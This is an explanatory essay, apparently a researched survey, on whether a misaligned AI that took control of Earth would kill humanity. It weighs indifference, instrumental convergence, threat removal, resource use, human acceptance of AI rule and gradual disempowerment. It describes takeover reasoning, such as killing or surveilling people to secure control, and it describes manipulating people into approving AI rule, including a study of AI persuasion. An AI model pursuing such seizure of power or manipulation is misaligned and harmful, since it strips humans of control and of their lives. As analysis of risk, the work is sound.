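# Would an AI that gained control of Earth kill humanity? Indifference, conflict and deliberate harm

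## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Whether an AI that gained control of Earth would kill humanity is a conditional question. It assumes that AI systems have already seized power from people, and it concerns what would happen to people afterwards. How likely a takeover is and how it might happen are separate questions. People can nearly agree on the overall risk of extinction from a takeover while disagreeing widely about what an AI would do after one. Suppose one person puts the chance of a takeover at 5% and the chance of extinction after it at 90%, which makes the overall risk 4.5%. Another person who puts those chances at 50% and 10% gets an overall risk of 5%.

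No experiment has tested the question directly, since nothing like a takeover has happened. The literature consists largely of online essays and the comment threads under them. Its arguments rest on theories of goal-directed behaviour, rough estimates of how much an AI would lose by leaving people alive, and comparisons with how humans treat weaker creatures.

### Takeover and what could follow it

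In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power held by civilisations from Earth. An AI is misaligned when its aims conflict with those its developers intended, and Greenblatt has gross conflicts in mind. The definition excludes human coups, such as a general conquering the world with obedient machines, and worlds in which AIs buy their power from people in deals that they then largely honour. Greenblatt also sets aside futures in which digital descendants of people, such as emulated human brains, hold an appreciable share of power. The definition covers one AI or many, though writers often speak of "the AI" in the singular.

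Assuming a takeover means assuming that the AI has aims nobody meant it to have, and that it acted to take power from people and succeeded. It doesn't settle whether the AI cares slightly about people. Greenblatt thinks an AI could be misaligned enough to take over and still care a bit about keeping humans alive, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would care even that much.

A takeover does not strictly require superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humanity as a whole at nearly every task. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), uses "superhuman" to describe an AI only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The difference matters because people could still hurt an AI that had barely won control, but might pose little threat to a superintelligence.

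From worst to best for the people alive at the time, the outcomes run roughly like this:

1. Everyone dies. Only this is extinction.
2. More than 99% of people die. Out of some eight billion, fewer than about 80 million remain.
3. Billions die, and a substantial part of humanity lives on.
4. People survive without power.
5. People survive and prosper under AI rule.

The step from the second outcome to the first is larger than it looks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live far apart and that some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would need another mechanism to reach every survivor. By their definition, a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct.

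Disempowerment means that humans live but no longer decide what happens to them or to the world. Anyone left alive after a takeover is in this position, so the second to fifth outcomes all include disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people stay healthy and rich, alongside extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never recover. The list leaves out fates worse than death, which Greenblatt notes as a possibility.

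Forecasters estimate different things. Some estimate the chance of extinction, some the chance that more than 99% of people die, and some the share of people who die "in expectation", which is an average over all the futures the forecaster considers possible. An expected toll of half of humanity could mean that half of all people will certainly die, or that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that no one does.

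### What counts as death

These definitions are hard to apply to unusual cases such as uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software. Greenblatt counts an uploaded person as surviving if they agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection, and as dead if they didn't agree and would still object after thinking it over. He also counts people as dead if an AI alters them without informed consent in a way that they would find as bad as death or that makes them an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it.

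Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of everyone who is human in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He does not count it as extinction if people knowingly choose to die out or to change themselves into something no longer human.

Three centuries is longer than anyone lives, so the rule covers slow endings. If an AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan but made sure that humanity ended with them, that would seem to count as extinction on Greenblatt's wording. But a commenter who posted estimates under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), excluded that case from "killing", along with one in which an AI freezes everyone's brain and revives people later.

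Soares draws the line differently, and would say that an AI had killed us if it replaced humanity with an improved facsimile. He allows that aliens might restore the dead, but thinks people warning of a lethal danger no more need to mention this than a religious person needs to mention heaven. He would not count it as death if humanity survived within the solar system at a low level of technology, though he thinks this unlikely.

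These choices can decide the answer. In the discussion under Greenblatt's notes, one critic thought an AI might reasonably upload people without asking, because it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought. Greenblatt concluded that a good part of their disagreement was about whether uploading people this way was death. This surprised him because he thinks keeping people alive in their bodies would take an AI few more resources than uploading them.

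### Indifference, means and ends

Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. The term describes a motive and doesn't specify how the deaths would come about. A builder who pours foundations over an anthill kills the ants as a side effect, and would have done the same on an empty plot. A burglar who shoots a guard dog because it is in his way kills as a means. He may bear the dog no ill will, but he would not have fired if it hadn't been there. A man who tortures a cat to death because he enjoys it kills as an end. Harm is deliberate when it is the aim or a chosen means to the aim, so the burglar and the torturer both do deliberate harm and the builder does not.

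A faint fondness for animals might lead the builder to move the nest if it took him a minute, but the burglar would probably still shoot. Greenblatt argues similarly that an extremely small motive to keep humans alive could prevent most deaths from an AI's industrial growth, but is unlikely to stop an AI that gains by killing in a struggle for control, or one that wants people dead.

The classic statement of indifference comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Soares puts it near the top of his essay. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". People here are in the position of the ants in the anthill case. To conclude that anyone would die, we must also assume that a very capable AI could lack all concern for people and that its goals would give it a use for their atoms.

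### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The first premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in a 2012 paper. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. To have a goal here is to select actions by how well they bring about some outcome, which, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, requires neither consciousness nor feeling. The name suggests a graph with capability and goals as axes at right angles. A system could understand human morality well enough to predict what people will do, yet not be guided by it. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a machine would come to care about people simply by becoming more intelligent, but how likely an uncaring machine is remains open. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes observed that the thesis describes a set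 of possibilities, and that it implies a high probability of alien minds only if developers draw from that set at random. The commenter added that developers are deliberately trying to build something like human minds. Another participant replied that developers grow these systems through a process they do not fully understand, and can only hope that good outward behaviour reflects the structure they wanted. That reply seems fair to me, but it supports uncertainty about an AI's goals more than confidence that those goals would not include people's welfare.

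The second premise is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources, security and power. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources, and Bostrom later generalized the idea. Grace illustrates it with two people, one who wants all things to be red and one who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but the two are still rivals because either project might fail for lack of energy. Sienicki and Sienicki give a more exact test, which compares two plans that differ only in their first step. If one plan starts by acquiring a resource, that step has instrumental value if the plan scores higher on average than the other by the standard of the AI's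 own goal, counting the downsides of acquiring the resource.

The thesis has exceptions. Grace mentions goals that are easy to satisfy and goals that concern only the near future. An AI with either kind of goal might have no use for a whole planet. She also doubts that useful AI systems must be consistent maximisers. A system might reliably tidy a house through many learned reflexes and never look for new ways to make houses tidier. The mathematical support for the thesis is also conditional. Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for many goals tends to keep options open. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that this result concerns ideal strategies and does not establish that trained systems seek power. These doubts count more against the prediction that an AI would take over than against predictions of what it would do afterwards,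 because an AI that has seized the Earth has already sought power, though it is uncertain how much more it would take.

### How the dispute arose

Soares wrote his 2023 essay for people who thought that an AI with no interest in humans would simply leave them alone. He answered that it would take the energy they need to live, and would remove them because they might build a rival AI. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the essay missed the key issue. He argued that killing people would gain an AI such a tiny fraction of the resources within its reach that even a slight preference about humans, kind or hostile, would outweigh the gain. He thought war, whether with people or between AIs, was a more likely cause of mass death than pure indifference.

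Soares replied that he had meant to show only what follows if an AI is utterly indifferent, and he added a note to the essay saying so. He still thought AIs were unlikely to care about people, but that was a separate argument. One reader of the exchange had assumed that nearly everyone in the field expected extinction. Afterward, that reader was unsure whether "P(doom)", the field's shorthand for the probability of disaster, referred to misaligned AI, everyone's death, or bad outcomes generally.

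In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argued against accelerationists who held that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He answered that a billionaire's wealth is no reason to expect him to send you $77. The next year he and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a blog post of the same title, Aaronson sums up Yudkowsky's long-standing warning that an AI might soon surpass human abilities and kill everyone in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with.

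Some replies came from people who reject the whole outlook. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, first published on the website of the company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community gives critics no standard argument to answer, only a central figure in Yudkowsky. Greenblatt also objected, though his views are much closer to that outlook. He regards a takeover as a disaster and puts the chance of extinction after one at around one in four, but he finds it implausible that everyone's death is overwhelmingly likely. He had begun his notes to persuade someone who expected far fewer deaths.

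### Whether the answer matters

Several of the people who have argued most about this question think the answer matters little. Greenblatt writes that whether 25% or 90% of people would die should not much alter anyone's actions, because survivors would have lost control of the future either way and that future would probably be much worse. Christiano finds a 10%, 50% or 90% probability of billions of deaths unacceptable, and also cares about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation. Soares thinks that whether people die out or end up in an alien zoo matters little compared with losing the "cosmic endowment", all the stars and galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could one day reach.

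In the thread under Soares's essay, Carl Shulman objected that most people do not share these priorities and care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He said that telling them they will almost certainly die, if that is false, would be deceptive rhetoric that frightens them into a concern they might not otherwise have. Because the claim is so useful to those who make it, he wanted them to check it as hard as they would check an inconvenient one. He added that climate activists should likewise not say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

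Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He suspected that most people would find, on reflection, that they care about more than pleasant lives for themselves and those close to them. He may be right, but that does not answer the objection. Greenblatt and Christiano can treat the death toll as secondary because they already regard the loss of control as a catastrophe. A parent who opposes advanced AI because she expects it to kill her children is relying on the claim being literally true, and the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance matters a great deal to her.

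## Why taking control does not by itself imply killing

An AI could take people's power and leave them alive. The simplest argument for expecting an AI in power to kill everyone is that more power helps with almost any goal and people hold the power now, but this only gives the AI a reason to take control. Bostrom adds two claims about people to argue that it would also have a reason to kill them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes him as saying that even an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to amass resources without limit and to eliminate potential threats. Bostrom then adds that people might be threats and are certainly resources.

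### The argument in steps

With its premises separated, the argument runs as follows:

1. Control is useful for many different goals.
2. An agent with secure control is safe from interference.
3. Killing people is only one way to be safe from their interference, and it has costs.
4. So a motive for control is not yet a motive to kill.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a precise version of the first premise. He treats each position an agent could be in as a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and more. An agent that maximises expected utility (the value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) picks the best lottery on offer. Adding lotteries to a set can't make its best member worse, so the agent never loses by moving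 to the more powerful position, whatever it wants. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is the most powerful position. Tarsney thinks that even near-absolute power would tempt most such agents, unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by trying to get it.

The second premise is close to true by definition if control is total. An AI with most but not all of the power would be less secure, and Greenblatt allows that it might improve its odds of staying in charge by killing most people.

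As for the third, an AI could also disarm people, watch them, keep them away from advanced computers or pay them off. Tarsney mentions both wiping us out and enslaving us as things an AI might do to stop people from threatening its power later. Killing people takes effort, may provoke resistance if it goes wrong, can't be undone, and ends anything they could have done for the AI.

Tarsney does not apply his definition to killing, but the application is short. An AI with absolute power over living people can kill them today, next year or never. Once they are dead, it has lost those choices. Sparing people for now is therefore the more powerful position, and no goal gives the AI a reason to hurry unless waiting costs it something. Blunders aside, there seem to be three ways in which waiting could:

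- People are a threat, so the AI might lose control while they live.
- People use or occupy something the AI wants, such as land, energy or a cool atmosphere into which it would like to pour waste heat.
- The AI has aims about people themselves, and their deaths would serve those aims.

An argument that an AI in control of Earth would cause mass death needs at least one of these three premises. One or all of them might well be true of a given AI, so setting out the argument in steps does not show that killing is unlikely.

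### Three imagined AIs

Suppose an AI wants only to keep running. Control gives it power stations, spare hardware and freedom from anyone who might switch it off. It has little use for the rest of the planet, and people matter to it only as a danger. If control removes that danger, the AI gains nothing by killing them. But if people under guard had a one-in-a-million chance each year of breaking free and destroying it, its chance of being destroyed within a million years would be 63%. An AI that cared about so distant a future might attempt extermination despite a 1% risk of failure. An AI that looked only a century ahead would face a 0.01% risk from its captives and would do better to leave them alone. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that a wish to survive leads to killing only when some threat remains, the AI looks far enough ahead, and guarding people more closely would not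 be an easier way to reduce the threat.

An AI that wants to run Earth well by its own standard is harder to predict. Control is most of what it wants, because it needs control to impose that standard. People are part of what it governs, so whether it uses that control to kill them depends on what it counts as good. It might seize power because human governments kept failing to prevent wars and epidemics, then keep eight billion people in excellent health. Or people might get in the way of meeting its standard. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes lists aims such as saving the ecosystem, making the planet beautiful or maximising law-abiding behaviour, and suggests that an AI could pursue any of them in a way that killed everyone. Even a humane aim could be pursued this way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell,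 in which a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to test its drugs.

An AI that gained control would have the most direct reason to kill humanity if it wanted as much matter and energy as possible. Nobody could stop it from using the whole Earth. People grow food on land that it could cover with machines, and unlimited industry would make the temperature and atmosphere unlivable for them. Unless some other motive led it to leave them room, it would kill them even if they were helpless and it bore them no ill will. How many real AIs would have such an open-ended goal is a separate question.

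All three of these AIs have good reason to seize control, so if an AI did so, we could not tell from that alone which of the three it was.

### Bloodless coups

Greenblatt says that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. He thinks this carries over to AIs, though he concedes that indiscriminate killing does little for human plotters and might do more for an AI. Restraint could help an AI keep human allies while it still needs them. An AI that could keep gathering power would also have reason to avoid early mass killing, which would make events less predictable and might provoke a stronger response. In *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AIs take over, the AIs kill people at the end, but Greenblatt judges that by then the killing made almost no difference to the AIs' chances of success.

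Several commenters thought the analogy weak because plotters want a population to rule and would lose by killing it, whereas an AI with machines to do its work gains nothing from having subjects. Greenblatt replied that rulers also need very few citizens in countries where most wealth comes from minerals, implying that such rulers don't usually exterminate everyone else. Another commenter answered that these rulers still have to sell their minerals, and that other countries have imposed sanctions on regimes for killing even a few thousand people. An AI that ruled the whole planet would not depend on outside buyers.

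The commenters are right about the long run. The ruler of an oil state depends on foreign buyers and on soldiers who might refuse to fire on their own families. An AI with its own mines, factories and robots depends on neither. The analogy is stronger while an AI's position is insecure, because it is unwise for any plotter to enrage people who can still retaliate.

But the objections only remove reasons for restraint; they don't supply a reason to kill. A dictator who doesn't need his subjects may neglect them, but he needs another motive to hunt them down. The commenter who raised sanctions did offer a motive, which is that killing nearly everyone removes an intelligent adversary. That argument assumes people are a threat, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with human coups. Greenblatt responded by asking whether killing 90% of people rather than 30% would improve an AI's odds at all.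 The most dangerous period may be when an AI no longer needs human labour but cannot yet ignore human resistance.

### What instrumental convergence can predict

Philosophers have disputed an earlier step in the argument, from the claim that power is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it. Gallow says Bostrom conflates the two. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad thinks the usual argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would probably seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money is useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other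 people's welfare.

Like other doubts about instrumental convergence, these lose much of their force once an AI has taken over. But Thorstad's strong claim ends in disempowerment, and there is the same gap between disempowering people and killing them. A bank robber has shown that he puts money above the law. Whether he would shoot the cashier depends on whether she reaches for the alarm and on how much he minds killing. An AI could likewise care far too little about human self-government and still care a good deal about human lives. Even so, the robber is more likely than the average person to shoot, and an AI that has taken over is more likely than the average AI to care little about people. A takeover is therefore evidence of danger, but we can't say how strong that evidence is without knowing why the AI took over.

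Thorstad also doubts that AIs would be so badly misaligned. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the objection, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power.

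Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, just as a state that seeks power need not obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. But other states can fight back, so some of the restraint we see may come from deterrence. After a takeover, an AI's restraint would have to come from its concern for people alone.

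Gallow's main argument is mathematical. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, an assumption he grants Bostrom for the sake of argument. He then asks which choices Sia would be more likely than chance to make. Given any two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. When she has three or more, some are more likely than others to be her first choice, and Gallow finds three biases.

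Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. To measure this, Gallow squares the probability of each possible outcome, adds the squares and takes the square root. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores ½. An uncertain act mixes outcomes she likes with outcomes she doesn't, so its value tends towards the middle, while a predictable act is more often the best option or the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has three acts to choose from, and her probabilities of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. She also tends to keep her desires as they are and to prefer acts that allow her more choices later.

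Gallow then asks whether any of these biases would lead Sia to exterminate humanity, and finds each case unclear. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to kill them could depend on how they respond, which would leave more to chance. People might cut short Sia's future choices, but having other thinking agents around also forces her to make more decisions. People might try to change her desires, but they might also help her satisfy them. Even if a bias makes extermination more likely, it could still be very unlikely, just as a person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but is still very unlikely to say it. After a takeover, this last point holds up better than the one about human responses, because people under complete control can do little that is surprising.

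A reader of the draft that Gallow posted online objected that none of his models included actions such as gathering resources or improving technology, so they could not show that an agent wouldn't take them. The critic proposed a different model, a world of a thousand numbers that runs for a million steps. An agent could spend the early steps acquiring intelligence, technology and resources, then use them to steer the numbers. The critic expected the vast majority of random goals to favour this. Gallow replied that he had proved results about every decision, not just one model. He thought two of his biases would point in opposite directions in the critic's world. One would favour gathering power early, because it opens up more choices and so is part of more plans, while the other would count against it, because those plans are less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

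Suppose the critic is right and the agent gains control of all thousand numbers. People need air, warmth and food within narrow limits, and very few of the possible settings keep all three within those limits. An AI with a goal picked at random over every setting would therefore almost certainly prefer a world without people. Gallow's result about pairs of options doesn't change this, because vastly more plans would kill everyone than would keep everyone alive.

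This is probably the best argument that instrumental convergence leads to extinction, and it relies on a version of the premise that people occupy something the AI wants. It assumes that training leaves no trace of human concerns in the AI's goal, and that the goal covers the state of the whole planet. An AI that cared about only a hundred of the numbers might leave most of the others roughly as it found them. Grace's exception for goals that are easy to satisfy also applies here. Tarsney distinguishes agents that are "easy to please", which find most outcomes close to ideal and mainly want to avoid the few terrible ones, from agents that are "hard to please", which find most outcomes close to worthless and want to make the few good ones more likely. An easily pleased AI might still see people as a threat, but one that was hard to please might tear up the Earth even if nobody threatened it.

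Gallow thinks preserving desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent means, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI has one less reason to treat people as a threat, although people could still switch it off. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's depend on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts can support the frightening conclusions.

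### Cooperation, avoidance and neglect

Other critics argue from how unequal creatures treat one another. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and most people ignore plankton. Such relationships far outnumber exterminations, so the critics infer that misaligned AIs would more often cooperate with, avoid or ignore people than subjugate or eradicate them.

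They add that greater capability doesn't by itself favour killing everyone, because it also makes narrower responses easier. A technology that let us kill every jellyfish in the sea would probably also let a diver deal with the one jellyfish in front of her, and most of us would settle for that. Fighting also harms the stronger side, because the weaker side adapts and retaliates. A related argument from economics is that AIs could grow rich by selling their labour within the law. They would have reason to uphold property rights, since an AI that helps to rob people sets a precedent for newer and stronger AIs to rob it later.

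These arguments work best before a takeover. The cases from biology and economics mostly involve parties that can still hurt or help each other, and after a takeover people would have lost most of their ability to do either. We keep bees because replacing them would be expensive, but an AI that could build better workers than us would not have that reason to keep us. The property argument is mainly a reason not to seize power at all. Once several AIs had seized power together, they could keep strict property rules among themselves that gave people no protection, as colonial powers often did with the land of the people they conquered.

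Counting species is also misleading. People rarely compete with plankton, so our long record of leaving plankton alone is weak evidence of what a stronger party does when it wants the place where a weaker one lives. Rainforest animals are a closer comparison, and they have done badly even though nobody hated them.

The point about capability still holds despite these replies. If more advanced technology makes killing people easier, it also makes guarding them or building around them easier, so we can't infer from an AI's power alone which it would choose. Monkeys and apes have lost much of their habitat because people had other uses for the land, but many are still alive, partly because some people have made a small effort to save them.

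## Whether people would accept rule by far more powerful systems

Even after an AI takes control, people may still be able to damage it. One way for them to stop being a threat is to accept its rule. If enough of them do, the AI gains less by fighting them, so it has less reason to kill them for its own security. This doesn't apply to an AI that wants the land people live on or wants them dead.

Whether people accept its rule also makes little difference to an AI that nobody can hurt. Acceptance could even make a takeover more likely, since people who would welcome an AI ruler are unlikely to do much to prevent it.

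### Four things called acceptance

People give informed consent when they understand what they are giving up and could refuse. For example, a town's residents might read the terms, vote to let an AI run their water supply, and keep the right to cancel. If the whole world made a deal like this and the AI kept to it, Greenblatt wouldn't call the result a takeover. People could consent to a takeover only after it had happened, when refusing would change nothing, so their consent would mean little. It is also unclear who could consent for everyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having no central authority and no explicit objectives, only a direction that emerges from billions of people and countless institutions.

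After an occupied country surrenders, its people feel resigned. They stop resisting because they expect to lose, and they may start again if they hear that the occupier is in trouble. An AI that understood this would keep watching the people it ruled even after they stopped resisting.

People can also become dependent on an AI without ever deciding to. A hospital might let an AI schedule operations, later let it choose the drugs, and after twenty years have no staff who could do either job. Delegating decisions isn't always a loss of power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely do it while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. They call disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, likewise treats deferring to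 an AI as harmful only when it distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really theirs.

The last kind is approval that the AI has produced by manipulating people. This manipulation could range from flattering news coverage of the AI's achievements to the brain rewiring that Greenblatt counts as death.

An AI concerned only with its security would care about what people are likely to do, not why, so any of the four could weaken its motive for violence. Manipulated approval might weaken it most, because devoted subjects don't look for a chance to rebel. Dependent people may want to rebel but can't run the power stations without the AI. People who give informed consent might change their minds, so their consent would give the AI less security. But only informed consent could make the AI's rule legitimate, and only while people could still withdraw it.

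### What people tell surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This is the best statistical support for the idea that people would accept an AI ruler. The organisation held seven rounds of online questions and discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants, corporations and faith leaders, and only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

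The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which covers rounds of about 1,000 people each between March and August 2025, reports that people were asked how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. That wording was milder than the headline. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* says that in one round "thirty percent more people" trusted their chatbot than their representative. This sounds like a comparison of two separate ratings, so the 58% may not come from asking people to choose between a chatbot and a representative.

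When asked more directly, about 37% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. Agreement had risen slightly with each round in 2025, but it was 36.6% in the project's ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, so the rise doesn't seem to have continued.

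The ninth round also asked what people wanted AI to do, and very few wanted it to rule. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, 8.4% chose another person deciding for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Even when told to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many people evidently think an AI might govern better than politicians but still don't want it to govern.

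These participants aren't a representative sample of the world's population. The organisation recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% were under 35. It calls the exercise a structured dialogue, not a representative opinion poll.

AI government had some support before modern chatbots existed. In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* The university's Diego Rubio thought this probably reflected growing mistrust of politicians. The samples and questions differ too much to treat the rise from 25% in 2019 to about 37% as a trend.

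People who mistrust politicians don't necessarily want machines instead. In a survey of 3,594 people in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), respondents rated their government's trustworthiness at about 3 out of 7 on average, yet 49% wanted it to use less AI and only 19.3% wanted more. A 2020 German experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions in public administration as illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported human officials. Similarly, *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions over to it.

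Even the 58% is weak evidence that people would accept an AI that has taken over. Chatbots are easy to trust partly because misplaced trust has few consequences. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's advice can ignore it or switch to another product. People trust their family doctors even more, but few would accept being operated on against their will, and fewer still would want doctors to run the country with no way of removing them. In the 2025 rounds, 55% of people trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. People who say an AI could make better decisions on their behalf are presumably imagining one that works for them, not one that has seized power.

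Still, we can't infer from these answers how people would behave under an AI ruler, because many people have lived quietly for decades under governments they would never have voted for.

### Pictures of life under AI rule

The physicist Max Tegmark describes several possible arrangements in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The most attractive is rule by a benevolent dictator, a superintelligence that works out what makes people flourish and divides the Earth into sectors with different laws. A religious person might live in a sector that strictly enforces religious rules, while someone else might study physics during the week and spend the weekend in a sector devoted to pleasure. Disease, poverty and crime are gone, but the AI watches everyone and bans weapons and any attempt to build a rival superintelligence. People choose how they live but have no say in humanity's future. Some resent the surveillance,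 some want more freedom to have children, and others find their lives hollow.

A protector god is an AI that hides all evidence of its existence and arranges for things to turn out well. People keep more of their old life, or at least the appearance of it, because they still hold elections and believe they are in charge. They would have no reason to rebel against a ruler they don't know about, but they couldn't have consented to it either.

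People have the least under the zookeeper, an AI that keeps some of them alive much as people keep endangered animals. They are unhappy about it. Because the AI wants specimens, it need not keep eight billion people or care whether they enjoy their lives. They could hardly do more than resign themselves to its rule.

The benevolent dictator in Tegmark's story is not a misaligned AI, because its programmers succeeded in giving it the goal of finding out what a human utopia would be and creating it. Yet it doesn't rely on being popular, and it disarms and watches everyone, including people who are content. An AI that cared less about people would have more to fear from them and less reason to treat them gently.

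### Losing control without a seizure

Tegmark's rulers have a clear plan for humanity, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without a ruler or a plot. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asked while people's influence over society as a whole gradually disappeared.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: these systems can't work without people. Workers earn most of the money that consumers spend, so businesses have to make things that workers want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have to keep at least some of these people content.

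If AIs took over people's work, businesses and governments would lose much of their reason to please people. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies would gain little by educating its citizens, and with automated police it would have less to fear from angering them. People could still have the right to vote, but voting could change very little.

A government might respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies and countries would also find it hard to limit their use of AI on their own. A firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to a faster rival, and a country that kept AI out of its army might fall behind its enemies. The winners could then spend their new wealth lobbying for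 more automation.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In the mild version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become richer than they are today while AIs control a growing share of the economy. In the severe version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it worthwhile to maintain the supply chains they depend on. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand or influence.

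In this scenario, a whole civilisation accepts rule by AI because it has come to depend on it. Each decision to delegate may be sensible for the person who makes it, but nobody gets to vote on their combined effect. The early steps may not look like handing power to machines. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will first compete with other people who work with AI assistants, and only later with AIs acting alone.

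It is less clear that the process would run to its end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they commonly assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. But mass unemployment would be hard to miss, and it might well arrive while governments still needed voters and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would by then be using their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. That could happen, but they don't show it would be enough to overcome the anger of millions of people who had just lost their jobs. They argue more convincingly that nobody would need to seize power than that nobody would stop the process.

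### Whether an AI could manufacture approval

An AI could try to persuade people to accept its rule. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive current systems are. The researchers, most from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in text, typically for about 14 minutes.

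The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AIs still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. When they came back, they were still about four points behind. Among people who had opposed the proposal they were given, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

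The AIs seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AIs to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were true, and people were largely unable to tell when the other side was making things up.

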